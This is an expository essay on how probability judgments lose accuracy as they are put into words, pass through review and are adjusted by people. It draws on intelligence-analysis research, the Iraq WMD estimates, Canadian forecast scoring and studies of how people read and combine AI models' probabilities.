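Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that in the written report to President Kennedy, this became "a fair chance of success". The report's author thought readers would understand the phrase as "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable.

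An early CIA survey by Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement about the meaning of "probable" but much disagreement about other terms. Several experiments have tested whether official definitions remove that disagreement.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers sentences from the IPCC's 2007 climate report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the intended probability. One group saw only the words, and another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The table defines "very likely" as above 90%, but only 6% of the people who had it gave a range entirely above 90%. Without the table, 3% did. Across four terms from "very unlikely" to "very likely", the figures were 13.5% with the table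 and 6% without.

This is a strict test, since a reader who answered "88% to 99%" would count as only partly consistent. But readers' best estimates were also wrong, always towards the middle. They took high probabilities to be lower than intended, and low ones to be higher. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports the same pattern in later studies. Some of this shift may be unavoidable, because a reader who is unsure about a word that means "above 90%" has much more room to err downwards than upwards. The reader acts like a rewriting step that shrinks the log-odds, pulling a calibrated "very likely" towards 50%.

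Printing the numerical range beside a probability word works better than providing a separate table. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues showed 924 people, mostly Australians, eight statements from US intelligence reports. One group saw the words alone, a second could click to open the ICD 203 table of official ranges, a third could hover over a word to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". The overlap between the range each person gave for a word and the official range averaged 32% for words alone and 66% with brackets. The table and the hovering made little difference. One reason may be that people don't look. The paper cites an earlier survey in which readers opened a linked table only one time in eight.

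Those percentages understate how well people understood. As Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, pointed out, the measure penalised readers for being more precise than the standard. Someone who took "likely" to mean 60–75%, entirely inside the official 55–80%, scored 60% instead of 100%. Mandel and Irwin rescored the same data by asking how much of each reader's range fell inside the official one:

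| What readers saw | Overlap, original measure | Overlap, rescored |
|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 32% | 51% |
| Words and a table to open | – | 60% |
| Words and the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Brackets do better on either measure. But even with the numeric range printed in the sentence, nearly a fifth of the average reader's range lay outside the printed one. Perhaps some readers gave their own view of the event instead of the authors'. Brackets also can't restore resolution, because 62% and 79% both become "likely (55–80%)".

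An organisation could correct more of this loss if each reader interpreted probability words consistently. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several reviews which found that individuals mostly use a word in the same way each time but differ a lot from one another. An analyst who learned that their boss takes "likely" to mean 80% could choose words accordingly. But the paper also cites other work in which one person's interpretation shifts with the context, for example with how common the event seems, and no fixed translation would correct for that.

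### What rounding costs a good forecaster

Friedman and colleagues ran the largest test of the other loss, which comes from grouping. They used 888,328 percentage forecasts that 1,832 volunteers had made in a US government-funded tournament between 2011 and 2015. The tournament's 380 questions included whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its band on various scales and measured how much worse the Brier score became.

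| Forecasters | Original Brier score | ICD 203 | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | +0.5% | +0.5% | +5.9% | +15% |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | +0.8% | +3.3% | +18% | +49% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | +6.1% | +40% | +236% | +562% |
| All | 0.153 | +0.7% | +1.9% | +12% | +31% |

Three bands correspond to reports that say only "low", "moderate" or "high confidence". Two bands correspond to phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that a claim is more likely true than false. If an editor deletes the phrase, readers lose even that information. The superforecasters are the top 2% of performers each year. Their percentage losses are large partly because their errors were small to begin with, since a score that goes from 0.01 to 0.03 has risen by 200%. On the median question, their loss was 1.7% under ICD 203 and 142% with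 two bands.

Rounding to the official US scale makes most forecasters only slightly less accurate. The scale works much better than seven equal bands because its outer bands are narrow. With equal bands, a forecast of 1% becomes 7%, and rounding forecasts this extreme accounts for most of the accuracy that superforecasters lose. For ordinary forecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts slightly improved the score on the median question, probably because it reduced some overconfidence.

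These figures assume an ideal reader who interprets every word as the midpoint of its range on the scale. A loss of 0.7% on the average score of 0.153 is about 0.001. If the forecasts are calibrated and a reader misreads every label by ten percentage points, the loss is 0.01, about ten times as much. The forecasts were also made an average of 76 days before the questions closed, so the results may not hold for forecasts about the next decade.

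Rounding probabilities to words reduces accuracy more when the forecaster is more skilled. An organisation that replaces its analysts with a model that forecasts better, but keeps the same verbal scale, will therefore lose more accuracy to rounding than it did before.

### Models as translators

In many chains, a language model chooses the words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how well nine models do this. In each trial, the model received 100 simulated risk estimates from a statistical model, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, clustered around one of ten probabilities from 5% to 95%. It had to pick one of seven phrases for the event's likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the prediction's uncertainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The estimates varied in how tightly they clustered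 and were presented as predictions about floods, cancer, drug reactions, gambling, restaurants or sightings of the northern lights.

The study's "calibration" score measures whether a model uses stronger phrases for higher values, with a penalty for phrases it never uses. It doesn't compare forecasts with outcomes. A perfect score is 1. On likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 and always chose the same phrase for the same input. Qwen3-32B scored 0.78, and the other seven models, most of them small, scored between 0.18 and 0.70.

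A model could score highly with the wrong words if they were in the right order, so the researchers also compared the choices with published numerical meanings for the phrases. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points on average, and some of that error is unavoidable because seven phrases have to cover ten values. Most of the others were off by 24 to 41 points, and all nine tended to overstate the likelihood.

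No model scored above 0.40 on uncertainty, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", no matter how tightly the estimates clustered. Giving them the summary statistics directly didn't help, which suggests that they had trouble choosing the words rather than reading the data.

However, the uncertainty test may have been unfair. Even the most widely spread estimates had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points around a probability of 50%, so a model was arguably right never to call such a prediction "completely uncertain". Each prompt also showed only one set of estimates, so the model couldn't compare that set with the rest of the series. When the researchers scored the answers against the actual spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

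The likelihood result is encouraging for chains that give a capable model a fixed list of phrases. It is weaker evidence about free writing, where Du and colleagues found that a model can drop hedges it interprets correctly when asked.

### Likelihood and confidence

The two lists in that experiment reflect a distinction that intelligence agencies also make between likelihood, which is the probability that a claim is true, and analytic confidence, which is how sound the basis for that probability is. For example, most people would say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

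Suppose two forecasts give a 70% chance that a supplier will be late. One is based on ten comparable deliveries, of which seven were late, and the other on 1,000, of which 700 were late. If the next five deliveries all arrive on time, the first estimate falls to 7 in 15, or 47%, and the second stays at almost 70%. A buyer who has to act today should treat the two forecasts alike, but one who can wait has a reason to wait if relying on the first, because new information could easily change the estimate.

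Readers often confuse probability with confidence, and take "likely, with low confidence" to mean a lower probability than "likely, with high confidence". If both kinds of forecast come true equally often, this turns calibrated probabilities into miscalibrated ones. But if an agency's low-confidence judgments come true less often than their stated probabilities imply, reading them as less likely could be a sensible correction. Finding out which is the case requires a record of outcomes, kept separately for each confidence level.

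ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, to try to keep the two ideas apart. A 2019 research paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, reports that the rule didn't end the confusion. Agencies disagreed about what the confidence levels meant, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The paper also argues that confidence and likelihood can't be fully separated, since the same evidence supports both. As an example of a nonsensical judgment, it gives a low-confidence assessment that one country "almost certainly will invade" another.

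Sometimes the confidence level replaces the probability altogether. Friedman and colleagues cite the 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election, which included the seven-band scale but used none of its terms in the key judgments. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers had to guess the probabilities, and the confidence scale has only three levels instead of seven.

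### The case against numbers

The UK government says its analysts use words because most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% could look too precise. Friedman and colleagues quote Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading intelligence textbook, asking what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". Some practitioners find even seven bands too many. One, writing in the national-security publication The Cipher Brief, complains of sitting through debates about whether something was "likely" or "very likely" when the customer needed to know only that it was likely.

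Kent's opponents, whom he called "poets", had a different objection. They argued that many readers take only a general impression from a text, however carefully the writer chooses the odds, and Kent admitted this. The experiments with printed ranges partly support the poets, but they also show that numbers in the sentence help.

Friedman and colleagues answer the charge of false precision mainly with their data. Rounding made forecasts less accurate, even those of untrained volunteers, which would not have happened if the difference between 60% and 70% were only conviction. They also note that an analyst who picks a term from an official scale must already have decided where the judgment falls on the number line. Using the term hides that decision from the reader but doesn't make it better founded. An analyst who is unsure of the figure can state the imprecision openly by giving a range,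 such as 60–70%.

The tournament data don't justify every digit, though. About three-quarters of the forecasts were multiples of five. For a calibrated forecaster, rounding to the nearest five points adds at most 0.025², or about 0.0006, to the Brier score. An organisation therefore loses little by this rounding, except near 0% and 100%.

The UK government's reason for using words is weaker when a model has already produced a number, because someone can check that number against outcomes. But a model's figure can be precise and far too high, as GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's estimates of its chances of resolving open conjectures were. Replacing those estimates with "likely" would have misled readers just as much and made the error harder to measure. A better way to decide how many digits to keep is Friedman and colleagues' method of rounding the model's past forecasts more and more coarsely, and stopping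 before the score gets noticeably worse. This requires someone to have kept the original numbers, even if the decision-maker sees only words.

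## What does the record of intelligence agencies show?

Intelligence agencies pass their judgments through several layers of review, and official inquiries have occasionally published what happened at each layer. The best-documented case is the 2002 US assessment of Iraq's weapons, which expressed less doubt after almost every handoff. But one case can't show how often this happens, and a much larger body of evidence suggests the opposite. Researchers scored about 1,500 Canadian intelligence forecasts that managers had reviewed and found that they were well calibrated, with the remaining errors due mainly to too much caution.

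### Building the Iraq estimate

On 1 October 2002, the heads of the US intelligence agencies approved a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons, the most authoritative kind of joint assessment they produce. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, in the view of most agencies, was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical ones and no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Two official reports traced what had gone wrong: the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) and the *Case Study* (2005) by the Robb-Silberman Commission, which President George W. Bush had created.

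The problems began with the source reports. Almost all the agencies' information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from one source, code-named Curveball, who was making it up. A foreign intelligence service handled Curveball and didn't let the Americans question him until spring 2004. Officials had already published a warning that another source was a fabricator, but the Defense Intelligence Agency never recalled that source's reports or reissued them with the warning, so analysts kept using them.

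The drafters of the estimate had three weeks instead of the usual several months, and they started from language in earlier papers. One CIA analyst told the Senate committee that colleagues couldn't argue with the text because they had written it in previous publications.

This reuse of old judgments led to what both inquiries called layering. The Senate Intelligence Committee accepted that analysts often have to build on earlier judgments. It objected that in this case they hadn't carried the uncertainty forward. One of its examples has three layers:

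1. A particular tanker truck was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity.
2. Iraq might therefore have been moving chemical weapons around in spring 2002.
3. Iraq had therefore restarted production and held up to 500 tonnes of chemical agent, much of it added in the past year.

The third judgment included words such as "probably", but readers were not told how much it depended on the first two. After the war, the agency that analyses satellite images looked again and concluded that the activity was unrelated to chemical weapons.

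Confidence also spread from one subject to another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the Robb-Silberman Commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq had little chemical weapons activity. Curveball's fabricated reports described only a biological weapons programme, but they changed the analysts' minds because the analysts thought a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

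### The arithmetic of layering

Suppose a conclusion is true only if three independent premises are all true, and each premise is 80% likely. The conclusion is then about 51% likely (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the first two reports present their premises as fact, the third analyst sees only one uncertain premise and reports 80%. With five premises, the real probability is about 33%, but the last analyst would still report 80%.

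About 51 of 100 such three-premise conclusions would be true. The 29-point gap between that rate and the stated 80% adds 0.083 to the Brier score, about eight times as much as misreading every probability by ten points would add. Yet the third analyst may be perfectly calibrated in one sense, since the conclusion holds 80% of the time when the first two premises are true. An audit that checked each step separately, taking its inputs as given, would find no error.

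The figure of 51% depends on the premises being independent. If they tend to be true together, the conclusion is more likely, up to 80% if they are always either all true or all false. If one being true makes the others less likely, the figure could be as low as 40%. The Iraqi premises were probably linked, because a country that makes chemical weapons also has to move them. The correct method is to multiply the probability of the first premise by the probability of the second if the first is true, and then by the probability of the third if both are true.

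The figure also holds only if the conclusion needs all three premises. Iraq could have had chemical weapons even if the trucks were carrying something else. If the conclusion still has a 30% chance of being true when the argument for it fails, its overall probability is 0.512 + 0.488 × 0.3, or about 66%. That is 14 points below 80%, about half the drop that simple multiplication gives.

Layered review can hide a risk as well as exaggerate a claim. Suppose any one of three independent faults, each 20% likely, would stop a factory. The chance of a stoppage is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If the reports on the first two faults round "unlikely" down to "no", the manager sees only the 20% risk from the third.

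### From the estimate to its readers

The classified estimate ran to 90 pages, almost twice the usual length, and opened with a summary called the key judgments. The Robb-Silberman Commission warned in conclusion 23 that such length encourages policymakers to rely on the summary, which had fewer caveats. On page 13, for example, after twice telling the reader that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, the agencies admitted that they knew less about it than before the 1991 Gulf War. The key judgments also stated that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". A CIA biological weapons analyst later told Senate staff that the sentence should have begun with "we assess". According to PBS, John McLaughlin, a senior CIA official, conceded that publishing the key judgments without sufficient caveats had been a significant error.

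The same conclusion criticised the phrase "most agencies believe". Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which could be used in centrifuges for enriching uranium or in artillery rockets. The majority that thought the tubes were for centrifuges included two agencies that mainly collect intelligence. The four that analyse intelligence of all kinds were evenly split, and the Department of Energy, which had the government's nuclear experts, thought the tubes were probably for something else.

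The department still agreed with the CIA that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but it relied on other evidence. The CIA would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. A reader who saw only that most agencies agreed could not have known that the conclusion's leading supporters disagreed about the main evidence.

Alongside the estimate, the president received the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles. The White House refused to show the relevant briefs to the Senate committee. The commission saw a limited selection and found that they had probably conveyed more certainty than the evidence justified (conclusion 22). Some headlines were more alarming than the articles below them. Articles also cited multiple sources without making clear that most of the information came from one. When an official asked a follow-up question, the answer often became another article,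 so one reader's interest could make a subject look more important to everyone else.

The public version was a white paper, which the CIA released a week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004), which compared it with the declassified parts of the estimate, the drafters deleted "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings. The comparison in the Senate report includes these changes:

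| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological agents | "We judge that Iraq has" some | "Iraq has" some, for use "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information", but probably at least 100 tonnes and possibly 500 | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Aluminium tubes | The Department of Energy thinks they are probably not for a nuclear programme | "Some" specialists think they are probably for conventional weapons |
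| Drones | Probably meant to deliver biological agents, but Air Force intelligence disagrees | "Most analysts" think they are probably meant to deliver biological agents |

The official in charge of the white paper told Senate staff that he had removed "we" for purely stylistic reasons. He didn't know whether the paper would name an author, and without one, "we" would refer to nobody. He also thought the heading "key judgments" made it clear that these were assessments. But a 1998 white paper had mostly avoided "we" by using phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests". Officials left out the names of dissenting agencies because they feared that Iraq would learn which cover stories sounded plausible. According to a committee aide quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, the officials responsible couldn't explain who had added the reference to the US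 homeland.

Deleting "we judge" may not have been the most serious loss, because the phrase had never told readers much about how likely a claim was. The white paper even added one hedge. In the classified text, the agencies assessed that Iraq was making four named chemical agents. The public text stated that Iraq was making chemical agents, "probably including" those four.

The drafters of the white paper also removed the admission about the chemical stockpile and a box of confidence levels. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the box showed that the agencies had low confidence in their ability to assess when Saddam Hussein would use such weapons, or whether he would share them with al-Qaeda. The white paper also omitted the judgment that he was unlikely to attack the United States unless he feared for his regime.

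Even a prominent warning can fail if the next reader has a reason to discount it. In June 2002 the CIA published a paper on Iraq and al-Qaeda and stated at the front that its search for links was "purposefully aggressive" and that critical gaps remained. An analyst on loan to the Pentagon's policy office praised the paper's evidence but advised ignoring the CIA's interpretation, which she thought played down the links. Her critique went to the Secretary of Defense.

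### The British dossier

Britain published its own dossier on Iraq in September 2002, based on the work of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which assesses intelligence for the government. The JIC had warned in successive assessments that intelligence on Iraq's chemical and biological weapons was limited, but the dossier did not include those warnings. Lord Butler, who later led an official review, called this a serious weakness. The Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004) reproduces his full statement on the review's findings.

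According to extracts from the Butler report in the Los Angeles Times (2004), the drafters made "strenuous efforts" to ensure that no individual statement went beyond the JIC's judgments. Checking each statement didn't preserve the warnings, because they were about the evidence as a whole. A text can therefore pass a line-by-line comparison with its source and still leave readers too sure. Prime Minister Tony Blair then told Parliament that the intelligence was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". PBS (2004) reported that the reviewers thought this description might have reinforced the impression that the evidence was firmer than it was.

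Some judgments also reached readers without an explanation of their purpose. The JIC had written one of its assessments partly for military planning, and the review found that the dossier included its "precautionary judgements" in shortened form, without their caveats. In the United States, analysts told the commission that they had leaned towards worst-case analysis because American troops might soon face these weapons, but the estimate did not include this explanation. A planner who sees a 20% chance of a chemical attack may sensibly order protective suits and write "assume that Iraq has chemical weapons". Someone who reads that instruction as a forecast will mistake a 20% chance for near-certainty.

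British assessments now carry a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence on the same page as the key judgments, according to evidence in *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, a part of the later Iraq Inquiry's report.

### How much the Iraq case can show

The commission described the agencies' main assessments as "all wrong", so even a faithful summary would have misled its readers. Many analysts told the Senate committee that more time would have improved the wording but left their main conclusions unchanged. Nobody recorded probabilities, so the share of the error that came from the review chain is unknown. Suppose, for illustration, that analysts were 80% sure of a false claim and readers came away 95% sure. The squared error would rise from 0.64 to 0.90, so most of it would have existed before the editing. If the claim had been true, the same editing would have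 reduced the error.

Not all of the changes made the threat look worse. The Carnegie Endowment lists several omissions that arguably made the public text milder, although Senator John D. Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, said that the changes "broke all in one direction". The white paper left out judgments that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents and that much of the chemical stockpile was new. But leaving out alarming claims doesn't restore doubt to the claims that remain, so the public text could be milder in some respects and still too certain.

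Both American inquiries looked for political pressure on the analysts' judgments and found no evidence of it, and Butler found no deliberate distortion. That makes the case more relevant to ordinary organisations, which also have deadlines, house styles and readers who stop at the summary. But only routine scoring can show how often review inflates certainty. Governments hold inquiries into disasters, so even a complete set of inquiries would miss the caveats lost from judgments that turned out to be right.

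### The Canadian forecasts

The largest such exercise is *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which scored forecasts made between March 2005 and December 2011 by 15 Canadian government analysts. The analysts covered the Middle East and Africa for the government's strategic intelligence unit. In internal versions of their reports, they attached numbers to their forecasts, choosing from nine values from 0 to 10 out of 10. For example, they gave a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

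The reports contained 3,881 judgments, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. Of these, 1,943 had a numerical probability, and 1,562 of those had a clear outcome. A few further exclusions left 1,514. Two experts from outside the division judged whether the events had happened, and they agreed on 90% of a sample of 50 forecasts that both examined.

A single analyst wrote each forecast, normally in extensive consultation with other experts and officials, and the analyst's manager reviewed it before it was scored. Mandel and Barnes therefore treat the forecasts as the organisation's product rather than any one person's.

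The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score was 0.074, which is 0.016 for reliability, minus 0.182 for resolution, plus 0.240 for uncertainty. The resolution is about three-quarters of the maximum for these events. The reliability figure corresponds to a typical gap of 12.7 percentage points between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Most of that gap was underconfidence, meaning that likely events happened more often than the analysts stated, and unlikely ones less often.

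To correct this, Mandel and Barnes applied a formula that multiplies each forecast's log-odds by a constant. The best constant was 2.2, which turns 75% into 92% and 25% into 8%. It cut the typical gap to 4.2 points. They chose the constant and measured the improvement on the same forecasts, so it might do less well on new ones. They also warn other agencies against copying it without first studying their own forecasts. Still, the result suggests that an editor who made these forecasts sound moderately more confident would have improved their calibration.

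The analysts were more underconfident in harder forecasts and in those that mattered more to policy. Mandel and Barnes think the analysts were cautious because they had to defend their work to managers and sceptical readers. One of the researchers gave a simpler reason in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, writing that it is difficult to be overconfident when you are right most of the time. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the analysts were more underconfident in the harder forecasts, since they were worse at telling which of those events would happen.

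In a later study of 3,622 forecasts, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2018), the same two researchers tested the objection that the analysts predicted easy things and found no support for it. In the earlier study, the events happened in roughly half of cases, but this didn't rule out the objection, because an analyst can word the same confident expectation as "will attack" or "will not attack". In the 2018 study, the researchers could score 2,013 of the forecasts, after converting their verbal probabilities into numbers. Calibration was again very good, with underconfidence, and the forecasts in key judgments did as well as the rest.

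The exclusions are another possible weakness. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts had no clear outcome, and a sixth of all the unconditional forecasts had no number, usually because the analyst had written "could" or "might". Mandel and Barnes rescored the set with each group included in turn. The Brier score was still good, rising to 0.090 with the unclear outcomes and to 0.097 with the unnumbered forecasts, which they counted as 50% probabilities.

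Some analysts reject this kind of scoring. MITRE, a US research organisation, quotes one who argues that nobody can tell whether a forecast was accurate when the predicted event doesn't happen. That is true of a single forecast but not of a large set. Others point out that a warning has to come early, before anyone can be confident. A warning might also prompt action that prevents the event, but that would usually make good forecasts look worse, so it can't explain the high Canadian scores.

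It is less clear how widely the result applies. Both studies come from the same researchers, and most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), a review of the Canadian research, notes this lack of tracking. The little evidence from elsewhere is mixed. An American study by Kelly and colleagues (1975) found a small but consistent overconfidence in analysts' forecasts of military events.

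The Canadian study also leaves out the kinds of judgment that failed in Iraq. Mandel and Barnes scored only predictions of future events, while the agencies' main errors in Iraq were about hidden facts, such as whether the country already had chemical weapons. The study also excluded conditional forecasts, of the form "if X happens, Y is likely", although layered arguments depend on such links. An agency could forecast elections and wars cautiously and still be overconfident about a secret weapons programme, where the truth may not emerge for years and analysts get little feedback.

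The study also did not measure the forecasts as decision-makers received them. The numerical probabilities appeared only in the internal versions, and the finished reports used words instead. Readers tend to interpret probability words as closer to 50% than the writer intended, so they may have read forecasts that were already too cautious as even more cautious.

The effect of the managers' review is also unknown. Managers may have toned down bolder drafts, or the analysts may have been cautious from the start. Mandel and Barnes had no probabilities from before the review, so they couldn't calculate its forecast value added.

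## Do people who adjust a model's forecast improve it?

People who adjust a model's forecast sometimes improve it, but less often than they expect. They improve it mainly when they know something the model doesn't, and many of their changes seem to have other causes. Unlike the Canadian researchers, several experimenters and companies have recorded each forecast before and after people adjusted it. In these records, the average effect of the adjustments ranges from a small gain in accuracy to a loss. Calibration can get worse even when accuracy doesn't. In one experiment, people received calibrated probabilities from a model and returned overconfident ones.

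### How people read a model's confidence

Before adjusting a model's judgment, a reader has to work out how sure the model is, often from its prose alone. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well 301 people in the United States could do this. Each person saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The three models, all now old, were GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, which answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o, which answered trivia questions.

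The researchers also extracted each model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer being right, which the participants never saw. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the model's confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, compared with 59% to 60% for the participants' estimates and 50% for guessing. So the models had information about their own likely errors that their explanations mostly did not convey.

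The participants' estimates were also less well calibrated than the models' own. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may explain some of this overestimation. To cover the whole range of model confidence, the researchers included many questions that were hard for the models, which got only 50% to 63% right. Someone used to chatbots doing well on ordinary questions would expect a higher score. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling the right answers from the wrong ones.

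In a second experiment, the models began their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The shortest explanations were about nine words long, and the longest were typically 115. People were more confident when the wording was more certain, as they should have been. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. So a summariser that cuts two pages of reasons to a paragraph might make readers trust a judgment less, even if it keeps every hedge.

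The researchers then looked only at responses to explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation using existing responses, and the better estimates didn't lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, people also chose their own answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell people the right one, but it would help them decide when to ask an expert.

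### When people see a calibrated probability

In an experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked 1,501 people to each judge whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true, could search the web, and then gave their own probability. They earned more for accurate answers. The researchers had already recalibrated GPT-4o's probabilities against the true answers, and they told participants that the probabilities were calibrated. The latest analysis of the experiment dates from August 2026.

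Participants classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost the same as if they had always followed the model (73.3%). Their own research helped when the model gave 50%, as they were right 62% of the time in those cases, but they would have done better to copy the model when its figure was below 33% or above 69%.

People returned overconfident probabilities. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false and 16% of those they rated as certainly true. An organisation that counted only right and wrong classifications would have seen no harm from this human step, even though it turned calibrated probabilities into miscalibrated ones.

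People can move too little towards a model's figure because they give it too little weight or because they give their own evidence too much. The researchers estimated both weights on the log-odds scale. If the model's evidence and the person's are independent, and the claim starts at even odds, the correct method is to add their log-odds with a weight of 1 each. Participants gave the model's figure a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence 1.6. In an earlier study by Agarwal and other colleagues, professional radiologists gave the model 0.26 and their own evidence 0.87.

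Suppose the model gives a claim an 80% probability, and a person's own evidence alone would support 30%. Combining the two correctly gives about 63%. The participants' weights give 44%, and the radiologists' weights give 41%. Both groups would reject a claim that is probably true, the participants because they trusted their own research too much and the radiologists because they gave the model so little weight.

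Correcting the participants' excessive trust in their own evidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the model would have raised it by only 0.1. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis. They suggest that professionals understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. This explanation is a guess based on one study of each group. If it's right, telling amateur reviewers to trust the model more would help little, but showing them how often their confident judgments are wrong might help more.

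People also worked less when the model's forecast was closer to certain, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the model gave 100% than when it gave 50%. Some of this reduction is sensible, because there is less to gain from checking a near-certainty. On average, seeing the model's figures reduced people's effort by around a tenth, and the researchers estimate that this did little damage to the quality of people's own evidence. The damage was mostly confined to statements that the model rated below 25%, where people's own evidence would have pointed to the right answer 2.7 percentage points less often.

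### Which arrangement did best

The researchers then tested five ways of dividing the work, with new participants:

| Who decides | What people see | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| The model if it is confident, otherwise people | The model's probability | 74.9% |
| The model if it is confident, otherwise people | The share of true statements among those left to people | 74.7% |
| People | One of three probabilities: 24%, 57% or 81% | 72.5% |
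| People | The model's probability | 72.3% |
| People | The share of true statements overall | 68.9% |

In the best arrangement, the model decided alone when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and people decided the rest after seeing the model's probability. The second arrangement, in which people decided the rest without seeing it, did almost as well, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But when people decided every case, seeing the model's probability helped by about 3.5 percentage points.

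In Agarwal and colleagues' study, people who saw one of only three probabilities did as well as those who saw the exact figure. Rounding to three bands did much more harm in Friedman and colleagues' test, but that test assumed an ideal reader. Agarwal and colleagues scored yes-or-no classifications by real readers, who weren't making good use of the extra precision anyway.

Letting people make the final decision appears to help less when the model is stronger. The researchers took their estimates of how people respond to a given probability and applied them to probabilities from GPT-5.6 Sol with web search. On a sample of 5,000 statements, Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. If people saw its probabilities and decided every case, the predicted accuracy was 83.0%. The best division of cases between Sol and people reached 86.7%, with people deciding only 13.9% of them. With GPT-4o on the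 same sample, letting people decide every case would have raised accuracy slightly, from 73.3% to 74.1%. The results differ because Sol is confident much more often, and people make the poorest use of a model's probabilities when it is confident.

These are predictions, and nobody in the experiment saw Sol's figures. They assume that people would respond to 95% from Sol as they did to 95% from GPT-4o in 2024. The participants were also members of the public checking facts that anyone could look up, and someone with private knowledge of a case could have more to add.

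### Combining a person's answer with a model's

An organisation can also collect the two judgments separately and merge them with a formula. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) worked out how merging affects calibration. They assume that the person and the model are both calibrated, but over different groups of cases. For example, a doctor's groups may depend on facts about patients that the model isn't given.

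They prove that the formulas they studied can preserve the model's calibration but, in general, not the person's. The formulas receive the model's probabilities but only the person's verdict. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of patient, which a doctor can tell apart but the model can't. The doctor would put the chance of illness at 90% for the first kind and 60% for the second, but records "ill" for both. These verdicts are right 75% of the time, so the formula gives every patient a 75% chance of illness. That is calibrated over all the patients, but it is 15 points too low for the first kind and 15 points too high for the second. In a simulation in which the person and the model had separate information, the average calibration error was 0.144 within the person's groups and zero within the model's.

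The same kind of loss occurs when an analyst writes "likely" for both 62% and 79%. Recording the doctor's probability instead of a verdict could prevent it, but this works well only if the doctor can state good probabilities, and the fact-checkers couldn't.

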